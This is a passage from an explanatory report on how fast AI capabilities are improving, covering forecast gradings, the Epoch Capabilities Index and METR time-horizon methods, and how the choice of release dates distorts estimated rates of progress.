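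Counting each prediction equally gives a higher figure, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and the authors didn't want these to dominate. The categories also differed a great deal. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. One company in the scenario was valued at $500 billion in June, a valuation OpenAI reached only by October. OpenAI's revenue, however, was about $20 billion a year, compared with $18 billion in the scenario.

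*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a new grade of 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecasts. This grade isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because it leaves out the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slower than predicted, and for computing power in late 2025. Progress may well still have picked up between February and August.

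In both gradings, the category for how much AI speeds up AI researchers' work was far behind the rest. In a comment on the February grading, the AI Futures Project explained that it had set the starting level too high because METR hadn't yet published its trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI. The project's later estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning of that year. Overestimating the starting level may have made the progress since then look slower in the grading than it was.

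Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the writers wanted a story as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The scenario therefore also shouldn't be read as what they thought most likely. Lifland's own median for AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030. Events that move at 75% of the scenario's pace can be slower than Kokotajlo expected in 2024 and still faster than Lifland expected.

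Some predictions by individuals missed by much more. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and marks it as mostly false. Someone else gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, within the year. None did, though a 60% forecast should fail 40% of the time. People remember and repeat extreme predictions, so a collection of them can't show what a typical observer expected.

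By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought that AI progress was ahead of part of the *AI 2027* scenario. On 5 November, METR had published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The researchers estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised them, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance.

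The AI Futures Project first judged AI's contribution to research to be the slowest part of its forecast, then within three months judged a closely related quantity to be ahead of schedule. Research may have changed that fast, or the estimates may be too uncertain to support either conclusion. Outsiders can't easily find out which, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

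Responding to the report in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought that many people should have moved theirs months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were working. If he is right, forecasters changed their minds when the news became prominent rather than when it became available, much as the wider public did with ChatGPT. Waiting may still have been reasonable, because companies have reasons to exaggerate their pace and METR's researchers were the first outsiders to spend weeks checking.

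According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the same group's forecasts had shifted later during 2025, then earlier in the first months of 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. An early impression of rapid progress evidently didn't stop these forecasters from revising their dates in either direction.

### Why an arrival date says little about speed

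Most records of what the general public expects concern when some kind of AI will arrive. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report such dates from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults. Between May and July 2023, they asked 1,099 people how many years away the first AGI was. Excluding those who answered "never", the median answer was two years, or mid-2025. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters still thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2032.

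There is no earlier figure to compare this one with, although it looks like the overshoot one would expect from a public that had recently discovered chatbots. The researchers also surveyed 1,232 people in late 2021, before ChatGPT, and 1,169 in the spring of 2023, but didn't ask either group about AGI. They did ask when AI would become sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. People gave earlier dates in 2023, when the median answer was five years away. This was the only question whose wording changed between the surveys, and Anthis and colleagues advise caution about the difference.

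It is also unclear what people thought they were predicting. The respondents who expected AGI in two years expected human-level AI in five, so many of them must have taken AGI to mean something less than human-level AI. In the spring survey, a fifth of respondents said that sentient AI already existed, an answer that gives no estimate of speed.

Even with a clear definition of AGI, the date people expect it depends on how far AI still has to go as well as how fast it is moving. Suppose two people both think AI improves by 10 points a year on some scale. One thinks AGI is 20 points away and expects it in two years, while the other thinks it is 200 points away and expects it in twenty. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, largely because Erdil thinks benchmark gains represent less progress toward it. In the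 AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so beliefs about pace and arrival date are related, but knowing one isn't enough to infer the other.

People easily confuse the pace of AI progress with the time left until AGI. In a LessWrong post on GPT-4, the author wrote that progress was continuing without slowing, but admitted when challenged that this was based on a feeling about how many years were left until AGI.

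The AIMS researchers also asked about the pace of AI development. In the 2023 survey, 48.9% of respondents called it too fast, 30.0% fine and 2.5% too slow, and the rest weren't sure. But "too fast" is a judgment about what would be safe or desirable, so a person could underestimate how quickly AI is improving and still want it to slow down.

### From a wrong forecast to a sense of speed

Forecasters can predict too little progress even when they overestimate its current pace, so these records can't rule out an inflated sense of pace. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100–180 million, whereas Cotra thought the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. Anyone who expects so little spending will expect modest models, however impressive the recent ones seemed. Exponential growth bias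 can also make forecasts too low, even when people think progress is faster than it is.

The change in the errors is more informative than their direction. In 2021, superforecasters expected MATH scores to rise by 6 points in a year, but the scores rose by 43. Forecasts for 2025 were close on most tests. If the excitement over ChatGPT raised expectations in between, it raised them from far too low to about right. However, the groups and tests were different, and Steinhardt's better predictions in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, suggest that experience with earlier mistakes explains at least some of the improvement. The later forecasts may also have been too low because progress really did accelerate in 2026.

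All of this concerns forecasters, who are a small and unusual group. Very few of the people who first noticed AI in the winter of 2022–23 wrote down a prediction that anyone could score. The AIMS respondents come closest to having done so. They gave the most exaggerated answer in any of these surveys, but the question they answered hardly measures speed. By contrast, Todd found that the public underestimated recent progress, but that finding applies to a period that began more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

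The test scores in these comparisons also don't cover everything that people mean by progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends suggest. He finds that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, the company in METR's report. A forecast can therefore be too low for a benchmark but too high for the work it is supposed to represent. Impressions may also differ from scores. The *Two-Year Scorecard* found that AI had met the benchmark predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, but that people hadn't felt the shocking leap he said would come with them.

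## Choosing a measure that covers several generations of models

Most of the forecasts in the last section concerned a single test over a year or two, which is about as long as a test usually stays useful. But GPT-3 and GPT-5 came out more than five years apart. Hardly any test was easy enough for GPT-3 to get a meaningful score in 2020 and still hard enough to separate the best models in 2025. Comparing the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore requires either different tests for each step or a measure that combines many tests.

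### Why one test rarely spans two generations

After GPT-5 came out, New Scientist reported that on many benchmarks the model had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the reporter, Alex Wilkins, pointed to MMLU and HumanEval. On HumanEval, GPT-3 solved none of the programming tasks, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. On MMLU, GPT-4 had scored 42 points more than GPT-3, and GPT-5 could have added at most 14 more before reaching 100%.

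Both tests had saturated, meaning the best models scored so high that further gains hardly showed. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and more than two years passed between one of these GPT models and the next. A test can also be too hard to be informative. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. And developers stop running old tests. When Obsolete looked for GPT-4's scores on the eight main benchmarks in a recent composite, it found only one, from a later version of the model.

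Newer tests give the opposite impression from MMLU. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, GPT-4 Turbo (a version of GPT-4 from late 2023) solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. The table compares that gain with the gains on MMLU. For MMLU, it uses the score of OpenAI's o3, released four months before GPT-5, in place of GPT-5's.

| Step | Test | Scores | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
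|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | MMLU | 44% to 86% | 42 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 to o3 | MMLU | 86% to 93% | 7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.8% to 65% | 62 | 4.2 |

Log-odds express a score in a way that gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. GPT-4 got 86 MMLU questions right for every 14 it got wrong, so its odds were about 6.1 to 1 and its log-odds about 1.8. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and scores of 73%, 88% and 95% have log-odds of about 1, 2 and 3. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.2, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of mistakes, adds 0.75.

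On MMLU, the first step was six times as large as the second in percentage points but less than three times as large in log-odds. Using MMLU for both steps makes progress appear to slow on either scale, while using MMLU for the first and SWE-bench Verified for the second makes it appear to speed up. The models are nearly the same in both comparisons, so the choice of test determines which step looks larger.

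Log-odds have problems of their own:

- GPT-3's 0% on HumanEval has no log-odds at all, because one can't take the logarithm of zero.
- MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses will get about 25% right. Correcting for this raises the first gain on MMLU from 2.1 to about 2.6 and leaves the second at 0.8.
- Near the top of a test, log-odds exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller model than GPT-5 and four months older, scored 99% on HumanEval, as Epoch AI notes. In log-odds, it is as far ahead of GPT-5 there as GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.
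- Scores rise more steeply on some tests than on others as models improve. A gain of 4.2 on SWE-bench Verified therefore needn't be twice the improvement of a gain of 2.1 on MMLU.

Epoch AI compared the two steps using separate tests for each. It chose benchmarks that the AI community cited widely between one GPT release and the next, especially those on which the earlier model had struggled, and found dramatic gains both times. This method suits Epoch's aim of capturing "perceived progress", because it uses the tests people were paying attention to. It is less suitable for measuring underlying pace, because a test on which the old model did badly leaves plenty of room for improvement. The method therefore favours large gains in every generation and can't show which step was larger.

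Epoch AI acknowledged that its selection was subjective and that percentage points treat a gain from 90% to 95% like one from 50% to 55%. It also lacked scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the tests, so it used the June 2023 version for two of them and an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo for the third. It assumed that these versions were at least as good as the original, which would make its reported gains for GPT-5 a loose lower bound.

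### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI, into a single score. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing.

To fill the gaps, they assumed that three numbers determine how well a model does on a test:

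score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Much weaker models score close to 0% and much stronger ones close to 100%, so the formula allows for saturation.

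The formula also shows why log-odds aren't comparable across tests. If the formula is right, a model's log-odds on a test equal α × (C − D), so a gain in log-odds is the gain in capability multiplied by the test's slope, α. The same improvement produces twice the gain in log-odds on a test with twice the slope.

Epoch AI can estimate these numbers because some models have taken more than one test. Suppose an old model took only test A and a new model took only test B. Their scores alone can't show how far apart they are. But if several models in between took both tests and did much worse on B, then B must be harder, and the new model's score on B counts for more than the same score on A would. A computer starts with the same capability for every model and the same difficulty and slope for every test, then adjusts all the numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible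 to the real ones. Epoch AI therefore doesn't need to judge the difficulty of any test itself. It normally requires at least four test results for each model.

The scale still needs two fixed points, because the predictions stay the same if one adds 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubles them all and halves the slopes. Celsius uses the freezing and boiling points of water for this purpose. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For its public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a model with a score of 150 isn't 15% more capable than one with 130.

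The scores are quite uncertain, especially for older models. Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 from March 2023 a score of 125.8 (interval 114.6 to 132.7) and the June 2023 version 121.9 (interval 109.3 to 124.5). OpenAI had made only an incremental update, so the drop of about four points is probably due more to which test results Epoch AI had for each version than to a real decline.

Four points is a fifth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and it is even larger relative to the step that ChatGPT users saw from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 scores 118.6, so that step is 7.2 points with the March version of GPT-4 and only 3.2 with the June version. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 24.2 points with the March version and 28.2 with the June version, a much smaller difference proportionally. The index is therefore better at measuring progress over a long interval than from a single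 upgrade, and a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

A single number also doesn't show what each model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images as well as text. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models.

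The index also depends on which tests it includes. Ho and colleagues think their selection was probably biased towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. Companies can also train their models to do well on well-known tests. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself, which reduces the effect of companies publishing only their best results but doesn't remove the effect of training for the test.

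### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's time horizon uses nearly the same formula but bases a task's difficulty on how long people take, instead of on other AI results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. An AI usually finishes a task much faster than a person would, so one with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

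METR first works out how long its tasks take people. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from a few seconds' work to about 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. For tasks without reliable times, it uses an estimate, usually by an expert.

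Each AI then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and β describes how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to two.

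The same curve gives an 80% time horizon, the length of task at which the AI should succeed four times out of five. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and completed the rest some of the time. The time a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI.

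### What changed in 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its task set, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also moved the tests to different software, which made only a small difference. The estimated time horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore went from 26-fold to 61-fold, although neither model had changed.

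The revision can change which generation made the larger leap. In the original estimates, the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 26-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR didn't retest GPT-3 and kept its estimate of nine seconds. Combining that estimate with the new ones, as METR did for its long-term trend, lowers the first increase to 23-fold and raises the second to 61-fold. Mixing old and new estimates doesn't compare the two steps fairly, but the result shows how much the comparison depends on a few dozen tasks. The new estimates also have wide margins, with a 95% interval for GPT-5 of about two to eight hours.

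In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves by removing a penalty that had made them all slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

The statistician Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR (2026), tested how much other choices affected the result for Claude Opus 4.6. When he changed the model's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the results were now better. The model had originally failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures made the fitted curve fall more gradually, which kept it higher on the long tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon to about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them. Barry thought the choice of tasks was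 the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

These problems are worst for the strongest models because there are few long tasks. None takes more than 30 hours, and people had completed only five of the 31 long ones under timed conditions. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 forum post, had already objected that the frontier moved from one hour to four that year, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. By the following February, METR (2026) considered even the larger set nearly saturated. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

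Neither measure covers all the generations well. Time horizons go back to GPT-2 but can't reliably distinguish the strongest models of 2026. The ECI can add harder tests as they appear, as long as enough models are tested on both the old and new ones, but it has very little data from before 2022. Epoch AI normally leaves out models released before 2023, and its extended version for an analysis of the trend went back only to December 2021. Time horizons can therefore be used to compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the ECI to compare GPT-4, GPT-5 and later models, but the two series shouldn't be joined because they measure different things.

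### Why "faster" needs a named scale

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady progress on the index would look like exponential growth in the time horizon. The table shows a hypothetical AI that gains 10 ECI points a year. Its time horizon doubles with every 5 points, and its score on a test with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2 follows the ECI formula.

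| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 15 minutes | 5% |
| 2 | 140 | 1 hour | 27% |
| 3 | 150 | 4 hours | 73% |
| 4 | 160 | 16 hours | 95% |

Between years 3 and 4, the horizon grew by 12 hours, compared with 3 hours the year before. The index rose by 10 points, as in every other year. The test score rose by 22 points, less than half the previous gain. Whether progress sped up, stayed the same or slowed down depends on the scale. A graph can hide this, because METR often plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, so steady exponential growth is a straight line.

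The conversion between ECI points and METR's time horizons is only approximate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 ECI points apart, which should mean four doublings, or a 16-fold increase, but METR's original estimates of about 19 and 137 minutes give a sevenfold increase. The ECI is also linear only in a limited sense. Epoch AI says that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this equal spacing follows from the index's formula, and a different curve could have spaced the models differently.

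Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal improvements either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's method did. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4.

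Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published time horizons. METR's figures may therefore be better for comparing AIs than for measuring how many minutes of human work each can do. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that the horizons had grown exponentially.

### Do these measures overstate useful progress?

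Critics often object that AI can do very well on tests without being nearly as useful in real work, and METR agrees with much of this. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking, whereas most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of what happened before. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since somebody who already knew the project might need much less time. It has also found that AIs do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks part of it.

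Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, gave another reason for caution in a note for METR (2026). Developers can train a model on any task that a program can score, and they do so extensively. This makes it hard to design an automatically scored test that doesn't overestimate real-world performance. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) likewise points out that this kind of training works best on automatically scored tasks, and that all of METR's tasks are scored this way.

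Success half the time isn't enough for many purposes. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to find. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. An AI that needs help half as often may make more complicated mistakes, and each may take longer to fix.

Results also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found similar time horizons for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. In some fields, human time may not be a useful measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between how much a job paid and how likely a model was to complete it. Kwa expected pay to reflect the hours involved, and he didn't know why it was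 unrelated to the models' success.

The usual reply is that a measure can exaggerate how much AI can do and still show correctly how fast it is improving. If the horizon in useful work were always a fiftieth of METR's figure, for example, both would double at the same rate. METR has found some support for this reply, since horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, although from very different levels. Kwa defends the long-term trend on similar grounds, arguing that human times for METR's tasks vary by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in timing them would have little effect on the overall rate.

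The reply fails if the gap between tests and useful work is widening. If the horizon for useful work went from a tenth of METR's horizon to a fortieth while METR's grew 16-fold, the useful horizon would have grown only fourfold. That could happen if developers increasingly trained their models on tasks like METR's. Kwa also acknowledges a weakness that his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out. The times for most of the long tasks are estimates, so a systematic error in them could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

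Ramez Naam's argument about real research at OpenAI is stronger than the general objection because it concerns the rate of improvement. If he is right that progress there fell well behind METR's trend, the gap between the two was widening. Four months of evidence from one company is a good reason not to treat METR's trend as the rate at which AI becomes useful in research, but it doesn't establish the actual rate.

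Kwa argues that finding this out would require measuring how long people spend instructing an AI, waiting for it, checking its answers and doing parts of the task themselves. That would require records such as screen recordings or the logs of programming tools.

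## Choosing the dates and working out the rate

Once there is a measure of progress, working out a rate takes one division:

rate = (second score − first score) ÷ (second date − first date)

The scores contain measurement error, and the dates depend on which events one counts from. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, the choice of dates affects the estimated rate more than uncertainty about GPT-4's score does.

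### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In Epoch AI's extended table of ECI scores, GPT-3.5 has 118.6 points and GPT-4 has 125.8, a gain of 7.2. For someone who first encountered GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT, that gain took 104 days, a rate of 7.2 ÷ 104 × 365, or about 25 points a year. But Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to 15 March 2022, when the first models in the series were released to developers. That was 364 days before GPT-4, which makes the rate only about 7 points a year.

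Neither interval shows how far apart OpenAI finished the two models, because each model also waited some time for its release. The intervals are related as follows:

time between releases = time between ends of training + second model's release lag − first model's release lag

OpenAI says GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022 and GPT-4 in August 2022. If GPT-3.5 finished in mid-February and GPT-4 in mid-August, they were six months apart. On those dates, ChatGPT came out nine and a half months after GPT-3.5 finished training, and GPT-4 came out seven months after it finished. The formula gives 6 + 7 − 9.5 = 3.5 months, the gap that ChatGPT's users saw. For developers who got GPT-3.5 in March 2022, only about a month after it finished training, the formula gives 6 + 7 − 1 = 12 months.

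A gain of 7.2 points over six months is a rate of about 14 points a year. This is less exact than the other two rates. If "early 2022" means any time from January to March, the interval could be from four to eight months and the rate from 11 to 21 points a year.

| Counting from | Interval | Points a year, GPT-4 at 125.8 | Points a year, GPT-4 at 121.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT to launch of GPT-4 | 104 days | 25 | 11 |
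| End of training to end of training | about 6 months | 14 | 6 |
| First GPT-3.5 release to launch of GPT-4 | 364 days | 7 | 3 |

The last column uses the score of GPT-4's June 2023 version instead of the March version, which lowers the gain to 3.2 points and more than halves every rate. The comparison between the rows doesn't change, because using ChatGPT's launch date gives a rate 3.5 times as high as using the date of the first release, whatever the scores are. We can therefore be much more confident that ChatGPT's users saw an inflated pace than about what the pace was.

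Correcting for release lags removes only part of the inflation, since 14 points a year is still twice the rate between first releases. One reason is that OpenAI started on GPT-4 before it finished GPT-3.5, so the six months between their completion dates are shorter than the time it took to get from one level of ability to the other. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, allow a check over a longer period. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the score rose by 42 percentage points in 34 months, or 15 a year. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it rose by about 58 a year counting from ChatGPT's release, but only 16 a year counting from March 2022. On this test, at least, the year-long interval gives a much better idea of the longer-run pace than the 104 days between ChatGPT and GPT-4.

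OpenAI could also have chosen a different lag. According to GPT-4's system card, OpenAI asked expert forecasters before the launch how its timing might affect competition between AI developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure to race. Had OpenAI waited, GPT-4 would have come out in September 2023, and ChatGPT's users would have seen the same 7.2-point gain over 288 days. The same research would then have looked like progress of 9 points a year instead of 25.

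The scores are very uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104.3 to 122.2 and its interval for GPT-4 from 114.6 to 132.7, so the two overlap. The overlap is little reason to doubt that GPT-4 was better, since it did better on most exams and people preferred its answers. But the gain could be quite different from 7.2 points. If one score is at the top of its interval and the other at the bottom, GPT-4 could be as much as 28 points better or 8 points worse. Both extremes are unlikely, especially as the two scores rest partly on the same tests and their errors may go in the same direction.

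A short interval also magnifies such errors. A 3-point error in the gain changes the rate by 3 points a year if the interval is 364 days, but by more than 10 points a year if it is 104 days.

The score of 118.6 may also not fit ChatGPT as released in November 2022. OpenAI had trained it further from a GPT-3.5 model, so it wasn't quite the system that developers had in March. The later GPT-3.5 Turbo models suggest how much the version can matter. In a newer edition of the index, from September 2026, Epoch AI puts three of them at 113.0, 118.2 and 114.3 points. A gain measured from the weakest would be almost twice as large as 7.2.

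### Which dates suit which question

The right dates depend on what one wants to know.

- **How fast is a developer getting better at building models?** Use the ends of training. Developers often don't publish them, and "finished training" can mean the end of the main training on text or the end of the later work on a model's behaviour. It has to mean the same thing for both models.
- **How fast are the systems that people can use getting better?** Use the first release of each model, including a release for developers only.
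- **Why does a person or the public believe that AI is moving at a certain speed?** Use the attention dates. They explain the belief and are no use for checking it.

The calculation goes wrong when it mixes the date a kind of model first became available with the date of a later product launch. Counting from ChatGPT to GPT-4 makes this mistake, even though OpenAI launched both as products. ChatGPT launched with a kind of model that was already eight months old, while GPT-4 was available to the public for the first time. The name probably made this harder to notice. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported the label "GPT-3.5 series" as new in the week of ChatGPT's launch, but developers had been using the earlier models under other names since March.

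Mixing announcement and release dates can greatly distort the rate, as OpenAI's o3 shows. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 on 17 December 2024 and announced o3 three days later, but didn't release o3 until 16 April 2025. Epoch AI lists both dates for o3, which scored 4.5 points higher than o1. The rate is about 545 points a year if measured from o1's release to o3's announcement, but about 14 if measured from release to release.

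Unreleased models raise the same problem on a larger scale. In 2026, Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before its public release (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), so they had seen a better model than the public had. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic put the company's trend on its own version of the ECI higher than Anthropic did, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. Including them makes sense if the question is how fast Anthropic's research is moving, but the result shouldn't be compared with a trend for released models. Suppose the frontier moves 14 points a year and models wait three months for release. A one-year comparison that starts with a newly released model and ends with a newly finished one covers 15 months of development, so it gives 17.5 points a year.

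Release lags matter less over long intervals. GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4 and scored 24.2 points more, which is 10 points a year. If OpenAI had released GPT-5 only three months after training ended, compared with seven for GPT-4, the ends of training would have been four months further apart than the launches, and the rate between those dates would have been just under 9 points a year. The same four months would have more than doubled the much shorter interval that ChatGPT's users saw.

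If lags are getting shorter, however, released models will improve faster than the models in development. When a lag falls from seven months to one over two years, the public sees 30 months of development in 24, so progress looks a quarter faster than it is. Lags can't keep shrinking indefinitely, because they can't fall below zero. When companies hold models back for safety reasons, lags get longer, and the public sees progress slow down even if research doesn't.

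### What different observers saw

We can use the scores in Epoch AI's extended table to calculate the pace of progress for people who started and stopped watching at different times. The table below uses GPT-3.5's score for ChatGPT. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus are Anthropic's models, and the others are OpenAI's.

| First system | Last system | Days | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, January 2022 | First GPT-3.5 models, March 2022 | 47 | 14.1 | 109 |
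| ChatGPT, November 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 104 | 7.2 | 25 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 456 | 8.0 | 6 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 981 | 31.4 | 12 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 352 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 233 | 7.4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 451 | 21.7 | 17.5 |
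| o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 96 | 7.0 | 27 |

Everyone in this table uses the same index and does the arithmetic correctly, but the person who watched from September to December 2024 saw a pace more than 30 times as fast as the person who watched from March 2023 to February 2024 did.

The ChatGPT rows show one person's estimate over time. In March 2023 it was 25 points a year. Recalculated when Claude 3 Opus came out, it would have been 6, because the frontier had hardly advanced since. By the time of GPT-5 it would have been 12. Starting from the first GPT-3.5 release instead gives 9 points a year up to GPT-5, so the late start still inflates the estimate, but by about 25% instead of 250%. A person can therefore correct most of the error by continuing to watch and dividing the total gain by the total time, rather than keeping their estimate from spring 2023.

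The rate of 0.8 from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus could be positive or negative, because the gain is a small fraction of the uncertainty in either score. The low rate doesn't mean that research had stopped, since Anthropic's own best model improved by 7.4 points in less than eight months as the company caught up with a level OpenAI had already reached. Somebody who used only Claude would have seen progress of about 12 points a year while the frontier hardly moved. The rate for the frontier can therefore differ greatly from the rate for one company's products over the same months, and people who use only one chatbot see the latter.

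The figure for developers who were already using OpenAI's models in early 2022, before most people had heard of them, is the most extreme and the least reliable. Epoch AI's estimate for InstructGPT ranges from 80 to 112 points, and the institute advises caution with its estimates for models from before 2023. Even so, a short time span can mislead experienced users as well as newcomers.

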